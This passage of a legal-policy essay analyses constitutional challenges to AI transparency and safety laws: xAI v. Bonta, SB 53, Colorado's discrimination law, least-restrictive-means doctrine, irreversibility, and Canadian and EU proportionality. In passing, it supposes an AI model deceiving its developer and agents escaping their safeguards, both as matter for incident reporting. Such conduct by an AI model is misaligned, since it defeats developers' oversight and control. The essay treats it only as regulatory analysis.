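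The decision is preliminary. The trial judge must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can survive without the rule on supplier emissions, and either side could ask a larger panel to rehear the appeal.

### Training data and *xAI v. Bonta*

The first major test of an AI transparency law concerns AB 2013. Since January 1, 2026, the law has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources or owners, its size, and whether it contains copyrighted material, personal information or AI-generated data. The law applies to free and paid systems released since the start of 2022 and does not exempt small companies.

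xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued over California's AB2013 on December 29, 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech, was too vague, and took its trade secrets without compensation. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries of their training data without suing. xAI posted one too. These summaries are quite general, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that compliance would reveal anything valuable.

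Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces much of his reasoning. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. A doctor might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI argued that California's real aim was to influence its models' outputs, and cited a complaint about biased data. Bernal replied that the complaint came from a labor group that supported the bill, and that nothing in the law regulated outputs.

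The judge was inclined to consider the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* mainly for misleading advertisements. He accepted that the information could help consumers, and he left open whether the law demanded more than necessary until there was more evidence. He concluded that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood.

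That conclusion is open to criticism. *Central Hudson* requires the government to prove that its law fits its goal, and the Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft* that the party with the burden of proof at trial also bears it at the preliminary stage. xAI could argue that if the evidence on fit was too thin to decide, California should have lost on that issue. Bernal instead resolved that uncertainty against xAI. However, *Ashcroft* involved strict scrutiny and a criminal law, and a judge might be less worried about a short factual summary on a website.

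On appeal, xAI asked for strict scrutiny and argued that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial list of its sources. California answered that the law requires only factual product information and that xAI had not identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal. In a brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, supported relaxed review for laws that provide accurate information about products.

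The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The question is fair because almost any fact about a model might interest some customer. The court had not ruled by November 28, and AB 2013 remained in force.

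The climate decision, issued nine days before the argument, should help California because AB 2013 also requires a company to disclose facts about its own operations without making it endorse any opinion. But xAI can argue that emissions reports mattered to investors' decisions, while few people choose a chatbot by reading about its datasets.

A broad ruling for xAI could also threaten the frontier AI laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that advocates on California's side think such a ruling is unlikely but would do great damage. xAI's trade-secret and vagueness claims depend more on the details of AB 2013, so they threaten other laws less.

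### Frontier AI duties under these rulings

A duty to publish an existing safety framework looks fairly secure. *X Corp.* suggests that a state may make a company disclose policies it already has, and most leading developers published frameworks before any law required it. SB 53 goes further and requires a large developer to write a framework if it has none. But the company still chooses its own thresholds, so the state does not dictate an opinion about how much risk is acceptable.

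The state would also have to show that a framework is commercial speech. AB 2013 helps customers compare models, whereas SB 53 mainly protects people who may never buy the product. California could argue that frameworks inform investors, as it argued about disclosures in the climate case. Anthropic evidently thinks the subject matters to investors, since it warned them about the limits of insurance. The argument is reasonable but less direct than one based on helping customers compare products.

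Summaries of risk assessments are more vulnerable to challenge because they can mix facts with predictions. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited cyber requests in a completed test, but the claim that it poses a low risk of catastrophe is a prediction that depends on who will use it, what they will try and how well other defenses work. A court could compare that prediction to California's climate-risk reports. The state could answer that the developer is describing its own product in its own words, and that its engineers made the assessment anyway.

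A legislature could reduce the danger by requiring companies to disclose the methods and results of their tests but letting them decide whether to interpret the results. Without interpretation, a raw score can mislead readers who do not know how hard the test was. Illinois will require an independent auditor to report whether a company followed its own framework. That finding is closer to a fact than a prediction about catastrophe is, although the auditor would have to use judgment where the framework's promises are vague.

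Among disclosure duties, incident reporting is probably the safest from constitutional challenge. The closest precedent is the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research & Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), which upheld an Oregon law requiring drug makers to report price information to a state agency. The court treated the reports as commercial speech, held that the requirement survived intermediate scrutiny, and rejected the companies' claim that Oregon had taken their trade secrets.

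An AI incident report similarly describes something that has already happened. When a model deceives its developer, the state could ask the developer to report only what the model did, and let officials judge whether that "materially" increased catastrophic risk.

| Information required | Fact or opinion | Closest ruling | Constitutional risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing safety framework | Fact about company policy | *X Corp.* on existing policies | Low to moderate |
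| Test methods and results | Past fact | Companies' own emissions | Low to moderate |
| Likelihood of catastrophe | Prediction | Climate-risk reports | High |
| Incident reported to an agency | Mostly past fact | *Stolfi* | Low |

The risk levels assume that courts outside the Ninth Circuit would draw similar lines, which is uncertain for New York and Illinois.

### What could be milder than publication

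Confidential reporting is the most obvious alternative to publication. The company does not have to address the public, and its rivals learn nothing. Confidential reporting can also be safer, because if a developer publishes that a certain trick defeats a model's safeguards, someone who wants to misuse the model can read the report and try the trick.

Confidentiality does not remove every constitutional problem, as the Design Code ruling showed. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to report their major donors to the attorney general. The state had promised to keep the names private but had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 confidential forms online. It also rarely used the forms to start an investigation, and could have asked for a particular charity's list when it needed one. The case concerned freedom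 of association, so objections to reporting AI test results would be weaker. But a state that collects confidential reports should be able to say who reads them and what officials do as a result.

Whether confidential reporting is a real alternative depends on the state's goal. If the state wants early warning of dangerous models, confidential reports could work about as well as publication, provided officials have the expertise to understand them. They would do little for investors, customers or outside researchers. The state could publish its own summary of the filings, as the Court suggested in *Riley*, but officials might take months to produce one and could miss errors that outside experts would catch.

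SB 53 already combines publication with some confidentiality. Developers can redact trade secrets from their public documents, and the state must leave trade secrets out of its own reports. Sokhansanj regards these provisions as a safety valve, though they also weaken transparency. They give California a good answer to a developer who argues the law could have protected sensitive information.

The challengers in the climate case also proposed enforcing existing fraud laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025). Fraud law can punish a developer for lying about its safety tests, but not for publishing no results. It might even encourage developers to publish less, since they could have to defend any statement they make.

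A state could also test models itself. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a government body can do this well, but it often relies on developers for early access. An agency with only the public version of a model could study that model only after release. It would also learn nothing about models used only inside the company or about the company's security failures. The state should explain these gaps in advance if strict scrutiny applies, whereas *Central Hudson* requires only a reasonable fit.

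### A duty of care in Colorado

Colorado took a different approach in SB 24-205, a 2024 law requiring companies to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring. xAI sued in April 2026, before the law took effect, arguing that Colorado was forcing developers to adopt the state's views on controversial subjects (HR Dive, 2026). The law's definition of discrimination excluded AI outputs that increase diversity or redress past discrimination, and xAI considered this exclusion evidence that the state favored one side.

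A duty of care can require more changes to a model than a disclosure rule does. A developer can comply with AB 2013 without changing any of its model's answers, whereas Colorado's law might have required it to retrain the model. Disclosure is clearly milder if outputs are speech. But a duty of care that covers only conduct, such as protecting weights from theft, can be milder than disclosure, as emissions limits were.

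A duty to avoid mass casualties would also be easier to defend than Colorado's law, because the state would not be favoring one social policy over another. The failed SB 1047 contained such a duty. That duty would have been hardest to defend when applied to a model's answers.

The Colorado case did not test these arguments. On April 28, without ruling on xAI's speech claims, a magistrate judge granted both sides' request to pause enforcement while the state considered new rules or legislation. xAI would have 28 days after Colorado acted to amend its complaint or ask for a preliminary injunction.

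### Whether disclosure prevents harm

The main objection to disclosure as a substitute for a stricter mandate is that it may inform people without preventing harm. A product warning works when buyers want to protect themselves. A customer choosing an AI model for office work may not care much about its safeguards against bioweapons, and someone who wants to misuse a model may look for the one with the weakest safeguards. Disclosure protects third parties only if it leads somebody else to act, such as an investor, an official or an embarrassed executive.

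Disclosure sometimes changes behavior, and the climate court relied on studies of that effect. But such evidence doesn't always hold up. In a 2003 study, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20 percent after Los Angeles made restaurants display hygiene grades. In 2019, Daniel Ho and colleagues reexamined the data and attributed the apparent improvement to an earlier salmonella outbreak that had raised the baseline. A state should expect a developer's experts to look for similar problems in any study of AI disclosures.

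Even a small effect could justify a disclosure law. Suppose publishing test results reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe by 8 percent, roughly the figure for emissions. For a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $5 trillion loss, that reduction would be worth $400 million a year, far more than the reports would probably cost. But 92 percent of the risk would remain, so disclosure could be well worth requiring and still be a poor substitute for a rule that kept the most dangerous models off the market.

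If California defends SB 53 by saying that transparency makes developers much safer, a developer challenging a later approval rule will quote that claim. California would do better to defend SB 53 as a source of information and claim some safety benefit only if the evidence supports it. The disclosures could then help justify a stricter law if they show that companies released models after alarming test results.

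## Irreversible harm and the demand to try milder measures first

The most convincing evidence that a milder measure doesn't work is usually that someone tried it and it failed. Massachusetts kept its weaker clinic rule for seven years before replacing it, and in that time doorways were crowded and some patients were frightened. A state that relied on prosecution or voluntary testing to prevent an engineered pandemic might not learn that these measures were inadequate until the pandemic happened. Requiring proof of that kind would leave states unable to defend a strict safety mandate in time, but requiring no proof at all would let them restrict speech by describing a disaster that nobody can rule out.

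### Trying alternatives and considering them

Chief Justice Roberts's opinion for the Supreme Court in *McCullen* can be read as requiring a government either to try milder measures first or only to study them. He criticized Massachusetts for not showing that it "seriously undertook to address the problem" with existing tools, which suggests a duty to try them. But he also wrote that the state had not shown it "considered different methods" used elsewhere, and that wording suggests study is enough.

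Appeals courts have since disagreed about whether a government must try milder measures first. In *Reynolds v. Middleton* (2015), a man who begged from road medians challenged a Virginia county's ban on soliciting there, and the Fourth Circuit required the county to prove that it "actually tried other methods to address the problem". In *Bruni v. City of Pittsburgh* (2016), a case about another clinic buffer zone, the Third Circuit allowed the city to prove either that milder measures had failed or that it had "closely examined" them and rejected them for good reason.

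The Third Circuit's reading fits the Supreme Court's opinions better. Roberts's general rule required the government to show that milder measures "would fail", and a government can support that prediction without trying the measures first. When the Supreme Court distinguished *McCullen* in *TikTok*, it described a state that "had not considered" measures other places had used successfully. The Court did not mention trying them.

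Justice Gorsuch's separate opinion in *TikTok* shows how a judge can assess alternatives that have not been tried. He noted that the government had spent years negotiating with the company, then considered two measures Congress had not tried: warning users and imposing criminal penalties for sending data abroad. He reasoned that warnings would not protect people who had never joined TikTok but whose details were in a user's contact list. Criminal penalties would not frighten agents in China, and violations might be impossible to detect in such complex software. Enforcing a ban on data transfers might also require the government to monitor Americans' data, which could raise other constitutional problems.

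It still matters whether a state has tried the tools it already has, such as prosecuting AI-assisted crimes. But nobody has yet committed the mass-casualty attack that a frontier AI law aims to prevent, so for that harm a judge can reasonably ask only for a well-supported prediction.

### When courts accept a prediction

Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government needs evidence for its predictions. Congress passed the cable law in *Turner* because it expected cable companies to drop many local stations, which would then lose viewers and money. In 1994 the Supreme Court sent the case back to the trial court, partly because the government had not shown how many stations were in real danger. The justices also wanted findings on less restrictive means.

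After the parties spent about 18 months gathering more evidence, the Supreme Court upheld the law 5–4 in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1997), deferring to Congress on both the harm and the remedy, according to FindLaw's summary. The Court judged the record "as it now stands", so the government could use evidence it had collected after the law passed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, arguing that judges have an "independent duty" to examine the government's interests with care.

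In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court gave weight to the government's prediction of harm even though the law restricted speech based on its content. The challengers wanted to teach two designated terrorist organizations, the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers, how to settle disputes peacefully and petition the United Nations. Congress had found that any contribution to such a group helps it commit violence. A State Department official explained in an affidavit that even peaceful help can free up money for weapons and make a group look legitimate, which helps it recruit. Chief Justice Roberts treated the effect of such help as an empirical question but accepted this evidence, and he did not require the government to trace a particular lesson to a particular attack. *The Supreme Court, Material Support, and the Lasting Impact of Holder* describes one purpose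 of the law, from the government's perspective, as preventive.

A year later, California lost *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, a case about selling violent video games to minors. The state relied on studies linking the games to aggression. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that these mostly showed correlation, and that the measured effects were small and about the same as those of Bugs Bunny cartoons. He refused California the deference Congress had received in *Turner* because that case concerned a content-neutral law. A state defending a content-based law bears the risk of uncertainty, he concluded, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice" (quoted by Smith and Fallow (2011), lawyers for the game industry).

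Commentators disagree about whether Scalia demanded too much evidence of harm. *Moral Panics, the First Amendment, and the Limits of Social Science* (2011) defends the result by pointing to a long series of panics over media that supposedly corrupted children. Calvert, Bunker and Bissell think the majority set the bar for evidence "perhaps too high". They contrast the majority's approach with Justice Breyer's dissent, which deferred to the legislature's reading of the studies.

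The laws in *Holder* and *Brown* both restricted speech by content, so the level of scrutiny can't fully explain why the cases came out differently. In *Holder*, the justices deferred to the government's expertise in national security and foreign affairs, where information is hard to get. Congress could claim similar deference for a mandate meant to keep hostile governments from misusing American models. California has no comparable expertise in foreign affairs, and *Brown* is the closer precedent for a state law about what a model tells its users.

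There may be a better reason to treat the two predictions differently, though it appears in neither opinion. By 2011, millions of children had played violent games for years. Any large effect should have been visible by then, so the weak evidence was a reason to doubt the harm. The absence of past AI-designed pandemics is much weaker evidence about a model that nobody has released. On this view, a state deserves more latitude when it predicts a new kind of catastrophe than when it predicts an increase in chatbot fraud, because evidence about fraud should already exist.

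### Grave and irreparable harm in two secrecy cases

In June 1971, the Nixon administration asked courts to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. The Supreme Court rejected the request 6–3 in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), holding only, in a short unsigned opinion, that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint.

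The Supreme Court justices explained their votes separately. Justice Potter Stewart believed that releasing some of the documents would harm the country, but could not say that releasing them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Justice William Brennan would not allow a restraint based on "surmise or conjecture". He was willing to suppose that the government could suppress information that would start a nuclear holocaust, but the government had not claimed that these documents would do so. Both justices therefore required the harm to be sufficiently certain and immediate as well as grave.

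Justice Byron White was confident that publishing the Pentagon Papers would do substantial damage, but stressed that Congress had not authorized an injunction. He also noted that, because the documents were under seal, later courts could not see what had or hadn't met the government's proposed standard of "grave and irreparable danger". A state that relied on secret tests of how well a model helps with bioweapons would create the same problem. The majority in *TikTok* avoided this problem by ignoring the government's classified evidence.

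Eight years later, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin reached the opposite result in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. An editor sent it to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, and the government sued to block publication of the technical parts.

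Judge Robert Warren thought Morland's article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not think anyone could use it to build one in a basement. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were historical, while the article contained technical information that a specific statute, the Atomic Energy Act, restricted. He also relied on a "disparity of risk", since a mistake in the magazine's favor "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Those deaths would be irreversible, whereas a legislature can repeal a bad law and a higher court can correct a judge's error.

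Warren first looked for a milder measure. The government wanted to remove only certain passages and had offered to help rewrite them. He saw no reason readers needed those details to debate nuclear policy. He proposed that five mediators, including weapons scientists and journalists, try to settle the dispute in ten days. He gave the two sides until two o'clock that afternoon to accept mediation, and issued the injunction when they did not.

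The prediction of harm was disputed from the start. *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the magazine's own record of the case, includes an expert's statement that many competent scientists might well work out the basic idea from public sources. Two government reports, one containing all three key concepts, then turned out to have been on open shelves at the Los Alamos library for years by mistake. In June, Judge Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin still refused to lift the injunction. He could not tell whether any foreign government had found the reports. The government dropped the case after other newspapers published the information, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, so no appeals court ruled on his reasoning.

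Warren's decision is weak authority, and its reasoning is seriously flawed because he compared the worst result of each possible mistake without estimating how likely either was. That argument would favor the government however small the risk. But Stewart's demand that harm "surely" follow is too strict for AI catastrophes, because no honest forecaster could claim that certainty. A judge needs some way to weigh both the irreversibility of a harm and its probability.

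### Option value and catastrophic harm

In a 1974 paper, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed the decision whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. Because development is permanent and a decision to wait can be reversed, waiting has an extra benefit, now usually called option value, if the decision-maker expects to learn something useful in the meantime.

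Suppose developing a valley would be worth $50 million, and the untouched valley will turn out to be worth either nothing or $90 million, with equal probability. The untouched valley is worth $45 million on average, so a planner who looks only at averages would develop it. A planner who waits to learn the true value can develop the valley if it turns out to be worth nothing untouched and preserve it if it turns out to be worth $90 million, for an average of $70 million. Waiting is better unless it costs more than $20 million. Claude Henry showed in the same year that planners who replace uncertain values with averages will make irreversible choices too often.

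For frontier AI, the closest equivalent to developing the valley is publishing a model's weights, because the company can't recall them. The argument for waiting is weaker for a model that runs on the company's own servers, because the company can withdraw it, though a pathogen that someone designed with the model would remain. The argument also assumes that people learn something while they wait, but a rule that prevents every incident may prevent anyone from finding out whether it was necessary.

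The law professor Cass Sunstein adapted these ideas for regulators in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under his catastrophic-harm principle, regulators should pay special attention to the worst outcomes even when they cannot reliably estimate the probabilities. He does not think irreversibility alone is enough, since almost every loss is irreversible in some sense. He also wants regulators to consider what a precaution costs and any catastrophe it might cause.

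### Mild first or strict now

A simplified example shows how much irreversibility matters. A state must choose between a mild measure and a strict mandate for the next ten years. The mild measure costs nothing, but there is a 20 percent chance that it is inadequate, in which case harm of $20 billion a year begins immediately. The mandate prevents all of that harm but costs $2 billion a year in delay and lost speech and research. The comparison requires a dollar value for speech, although courts don't assign one.

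If the harm is reversible, the state can stop it after the first year by switching to the mandate, but if it is irreversible, it continues for all ten years whatever the state does. A third policy is to impose the mandate for three years while researchers test whether the mild measure would be enough, then keep the mandate only if they find the mild measure insufficient.

| Policy | Expected cost if harm is reversible | Expected cost if harm is irreversible |
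|---|---|---|
| Mild first, strict after a failure | $7.6 billion | $40 billion |
| Strict for ten years | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Strict for three years, then follow the tests | $8.8 billion | $8.8 billion |

Starting with the mild measure is the best policy if the harm is reversible, because it then costs 0.2 × ($20 billion + 9 × $2 billion), or $7.6 billion. It is the worst policy if the harm is irreversible, because the cost rises to 0.2 × $200 billion, or $40 billion. The yearly harm is the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from whether the state can stop it.

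The ten-year mandate is unnecessary in four cases out of five, which wastes an expected $16 billion. The three-year version avoids much of that waste. Its advantage depends on how accurate the tests are, but remains even if they make some errors. If the tests wrongly approved an inadequate mild measure one time in ten, the expected cost with irreversible harm would rise to about $11.3 billion.

The example also shows how strong the state's evidence needs to be. When the harm is reversible, a ten-year mandate is better than starting with a milder measure only if the milder measure has more than about a 53 percent chance of being inadequate. When the harm is irreversible, that threshold falls to 10 percent. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason for a court to accept less certainty, but the state must still show that the risk is above some minimum.

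Courts do not apply this test. Under *Playboy*, free expression prevails when the two sides are evenly balanced, and strict scrutiny does not openly weigh costs against benefits. A state could still use this reasoning to argue that a measure that must fail once before it works is less effective than one that prevents the first failure.

### Whether the argument justifies too much

The minimum probability of harm needed to justify a mandate falls as the predicted loss grows. If the irreversible loss were $5 trillion, a ten-year mandate costing $20 billion would be worthwhile even if the probability of that loss over the decade were only 0.4 percent. By the same reasoning, a government could justify banning biology textbooks if it imagined a large enough loss. Justice Hugo Black expressed a similar worry in the Pentagon Papers case, calling "security" a "broad, vague generality" that should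 not override the First Amendment.

Small probabilities are also easy to assert and hard to check. A $5 trillion loss has an expected cost of $5 billion a year if the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000, but $50 million if it is 1 in 100,000. A decade without a catastrophe would hardly help settle which estimate is right, because it has about a 99 percent chance under the higher one and a 99.99 percent chance under the lower one. Erwin Chemerinsky, in the ABA Journal, criticized the justices in *TikTok* for deferring to Congress without testing how real the threat was.

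A legislature can partly meet both objections by limiting a law to harms with a specific, testable cause. The dissenters in *Holder* complained that the government's theory had "no natural stopping place", since almost any help might make a terrorist group look legitimate. Roberts answered that the law covered only help given in coordination with the group or under its direction, not independent advocacy. An AI law could similarly cover only models that meet a stated test for dangerous abilities. A developer could then challenge the test, though the estimate of catastrophe would still be imprecise.

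Restrictions can cause irreversible losses too. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), a plurality of the Supreme Court wrote that losing First Amendment freedoms "for even minimal periods of time, unquestionably constitutes irreparable injury". If a mandate delays a model that would have helped find a cancer drug, some patients will die before the drug arrives. A legislature can repeal a bad law, as Warren argued, but repeal does not help those patients or restore a debate that people needed to have before an election.

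This objection changes the figures but not the method. If the mandate in the example cost $4 billion a year instead of $2 billion, keeping it for ten years would cost $40 billion, the same as trying the mild measure first when the harm is irreversible. To make the comparison honestly, a state has to include lost research.

### Laws that expire or wait for a trigger

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This limits how long a needless restriction can last, which suits a field where evidence soon goes out of date. Gorsuch remarked in *TikTok* that "less dramatic and more effective solutions may emerge" with time, and a sunset clause requires the legislature to decide whether they have.

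Legislatures often renew laws that have sunset clauses with little thought. In 2006, Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act that were due to expire. A stronger clause would require new findings on each milder measure before any renewal. Courts can also object to outdated evidence. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula that decided which states needed federal permission to change their voting rules, because Congress had renewed it using decades-old data. But a state would still have to justify its law for the first three years, because a sunset clause doesn't remove that burden while the law is in force.

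A capability trigger applies a strict duty only when a model can do something dangerous. For example, a state could require approval only for models that break into a well-defended test network without human help. The state would then have to prove what a model can do, which is much easier than proving that a catastrophe will follow.

The trigger also reduces the burden on speech. If it cut the cost of the mandate in the example from $2 billion to $400 million a year, the minimum risk needed to justify a ten-year mandate against irreversible harm would fall from 10 percent to 2 percent. This assumes the trigger catches every dangerous model, which is optimistic because Anthropic has said it could no longer tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Missing a threshold matters most when a company publishes the model's weights.

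### Evidence without a catastrophe

Near misses can help a state estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened. Since 1979, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has examined incidents at reactors and estimated how likely each was to have damaged the core if other safeguards had also failed. A state could do the same for escapes by AI agents. If developers reported 30 serious escapes a year, and the remaining safeguards had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each time, the yearly risk of a disaster would be about 3 percent. The 1 in 1,000 figure would be uncertain, but engineers could test those safeguards. The method works less well for biological attacks, which may happen without any near misses first.

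A regulator can also test many of the milder measures on a harmless substitute for the real danger. Investigators can send DNA suppliers test orders that should raise an alarm but could not produce a working pathogen. Specialists can attack the safeguards that companies maintain voluntarily and record how hard they are to defeat. Police can practice identifying an intruder from the traces left on a test network and record how long it takes.

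Such trials resolve much of the original difficulty, because the state can observe a milder measure failing without anyone getting hurt. They might satisfy even the Fourth Circuit's demand that a government actually try other methods. They work best for measures that physically or technically block an attack. Deterrence is harder to test this way, because a volunteer playing a terrorist has no reason to fear prison.

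## Minimal impairment in Canada and necessity in Europe

Canadian and European courts also compare restrictions on speech with milder measures, but they give legislatures more room than American courts do to act on uncertain predictions. The First Amendment lists no exceptions, so American judges developed the levels of scrutiny themselves. Section 1 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms allows "reasonable limits" on rights if the government can demonstrably justify them, and the European texts contain similar clauses. Beschle, comparing free-speech cases in the United States and Canada, warns against making too much of the wording, since judges can balance interests under an absolute text or draw rigid lines under one that provides for balancing.

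### The Oakes test

David Oakes had eight small vials of hashish oil and $619.45 in cash when police arrested him. Canadian law presumed that anyone caught with illegal drugs meant to sell them unless the accused proved otherwise. In 1986, the Supreme Court of Canada held that this rule violated the presumption of innocence, as Beaudoin (2006) recounts in *Oakes Case (R v. Oakes)*.

The judges used the case to set out a test for limits on Charter rights. The government must show that its goal is important enough to justify limiting a right. It must also prove that the law is rationally connected to the goal, that it impairs the right as little as reasonably possible (minimal impairment), and that its benefits outweigh its harm to the right. The drug law failed on rational connection because having a small amount of a drug does not suggest an intention to sell it.

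Because the same test covers nearly every speech law, a developer and a Canadian government would have less reason to dispute whether a safety mandate is content-based. They would argue about how strictly to apply the minimal-impairment step. According to a Simon Fraser University summary, the court relaxed that step within months of setting it out, in a case about Sunday shop closing, by allowing legislatures a reasonable margin instead of holding them to a precise line. Choudhry (2006) also describes a quick retreat from the strict version of the test.

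### Advertising to children and advertising tobacco

The Supreme Court of Canada confirmed its retreat from a strict minimal impairment test in *Irwin Toy Ltd. v. Québec (Procureur général)* (1989). Quebec had effectively banned television advertising aimed at children under 13, and a toy company challenged the ban. The majority accepted that less intrusive options existed but thought they reflected more modest goals. It would not "require legislatures to choose the least ambitious means to protect vulnerable groups". The strongest evidence, a report by staff of the U.S. Federal Trade Commission, concerned children up to about six. The majority still let Quebec draw the line at 13, because the province needed only a reasonable basis for its choice. Two of the five judges would have struck down the ban.

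A Canadian government could cite this reasoning to defend a computing threshold that covers some harmless models. It could also cite the court's distinction between laws aimed at the meaning of an activity and laws aimed only at its physical results. Laws of the second kind do not have the purpose of restricting expression, so the government might not have to justify a duty to protect model weights from theft.

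In *RJR MacDonald Inc. v. Canada (Attorney General)* (1995), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down Parliament's 1988 ban on all tobacco advertising in Canadian media by five votes to four. Justice Beverley McLachlin accepted as common sense that "lifestyle" advertising, which associates smoking with an attractive way of life, encourages people to smoke. But she saw no sign that plain information about brands or tar levels did so. Parliament could have banned only lifestyle advertising, banned advertising aimed at young people, or relied on warning labels, which the health department had preferred.

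The government offered no evidence that a total ban would work better than a partial one. It had studied the alternatives but refused at trial to disclose that study and about 500 other documents. McLachlin found it hard not to infer that the study would have hurt the government's case. Justice Frank Iacobucci added that when nobody can tell whether a partial ban would work as well, the legislature must choose the partial ban. The U.S. Supreme Court took much the same approach to evenly balanced evidence in *Playboy*.

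Parliament then passed a narrower law. It allowed information and brand advertising aimed mainly at adults, but banned lifestyle advertising and any advertising that might appeal to young people. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously upheld the law in *Canada (Attorney General) v. JTI MacDonald Corp* (2007). McLachlin wrote that, on complex social problems, Parliament need only choose one of several reasonable alternatives. She also warned that a milder solution imagined "in the calm of the courtroom" might not be reasonably effective.

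The tobacco cases suggest that a Canadian government can win with incomplete evidence but should not hide the evidence it has. This could make AI laws harder to defend, since officials may want to keep tests of a model's weapons abilities secret. A judge would probably be more forgiving if the government published a summary of the results and explained why the details were dangerous.

The lack of a past catastrophe would hurt the government's case less in Canada than in the United States. In *Harper v. Canada* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada accepted a "reasoned apprehension" of harm and upheld limits on election spending by outside groups, although the evidence was inconclusive. The state lost *Brown*, the American case about violent video games, with similarly inconclusive evidence.

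### How effective an alternative must be

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009) concerned religion, but it contains the court's clearest account of what counts as an alternative. Members of the colony believed that the Second Commandment forbade them to be photographed. For almost 30 years, Alberta had exempted people with such beliefs from having photographs on their driver's licenses. In 2003, it began requiring a photograph of every driver, so that software could check whether anyone held licenses under two names.

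The colony proposed licenses without photographs, stamped "Not to be used for identification purposes". The stamp might stop a thief from using a stolen license as identification, but someone could still take over a member's identity because the database would have no photograph to check. McLachlin, by then chief justice, rejected the proposal for that reason, and Alberta won by four votes to three.

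She also said that an alternative need not achieve the government's goal to exactly the same degree as the law. The court should look for a less drastic way of achieving the goal "in a real and substantial manner". Otherwise, a government could defeat every alternative by defining its goal very precisely.

McLachlin did not apply her own standard very generously. The colony pointed out that only a few hundred people wanted the exemption, while more than 700,000 Albertans had no license and so no photograph in the database. She answered that even a small increase in risk counted against the proposal at the minimal impairment step, and that the goal was to protect the licensing system, not to prevent all identity theft. How small the risk was mattered only in the final balancing, where she thought the colony could hire drivers. Ginn (2015), in *Alberta v Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony*,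 notes how much weight the majority gave to this final step, which courts had largely ignored.

A small AI developer might similarly argue that it should be exempt from a testing mandate because it adds little to the total risk. The government would reply that one untested model can undermine the whole system. That reply is stronger for AI than for driver's licenses if the exempt company can build a model as dangerous as those of its larger rivals. Otherwise, the exemption would add almost no risk.

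### Necessity in European Union law

The Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg decides whether EU laws respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies a separate treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, to 46 countries. The EU has not joined that treaty, but its Charter gives rights found in both documents the same basic meaning, so the Strasbourg court's speech cases influence the Luxembourg court.

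Article 52(1) of the EU Charter allows a legal limit on a right if it leaves the essence of the right intact, is necessary, and genuinely serves a public interest or protects other people's rights. The leading tobacco case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2016 decision in *Philip Morris Brands SARL v Secretary of State for Health*. The directive the companies challenged banned flavors such as menthol and required picture warnings covering 65 percent of each pack, as Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris Brands SARL et al. v. Secretary of State for Health* explains. The directive also banned some statements on packs even if true.

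The companies lost on every ground. The EU must choose the least burdensome of several suitable measures, but the Court counts a milder measure as an alternative only if it would work equally well. When a measure involves complex political, economic and social choices, the Court intervenes only if the measure is manifestly inappropriate. The Court thought that public health outweighed the companies' interest in commercial speech. In a companion case, Poland suggested higher age limits for flavored tobacco. The Court answered that age limits would not make flavored tobacco less attractive to people old enough to buy it, and that sellers could easily get around them.

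A later challenge by Poland is closer to AI. An EU copyright directive effectively required large platforms to screen uploads automatically. Poland proposed that platforms should only have to remove infringing material after a complaint. In *Poland v. Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court agreed that this would restrict expression less but said it would not protect copyright as well. It upheld the duty to screen, provided that filters adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful material.

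That condition would matter for a duty to block dangerous answers. If EU officials required a filter as broad as the one SecureBio found on an Anthropic model, a developer or a researcher would have a good argument that it blocks too much.

The Court does not always defer to the legislature. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a directive that made phone companies keep records of everyone's calls, after applying strict review because the intrusion on privacy was so serious.

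### The precautionary principle

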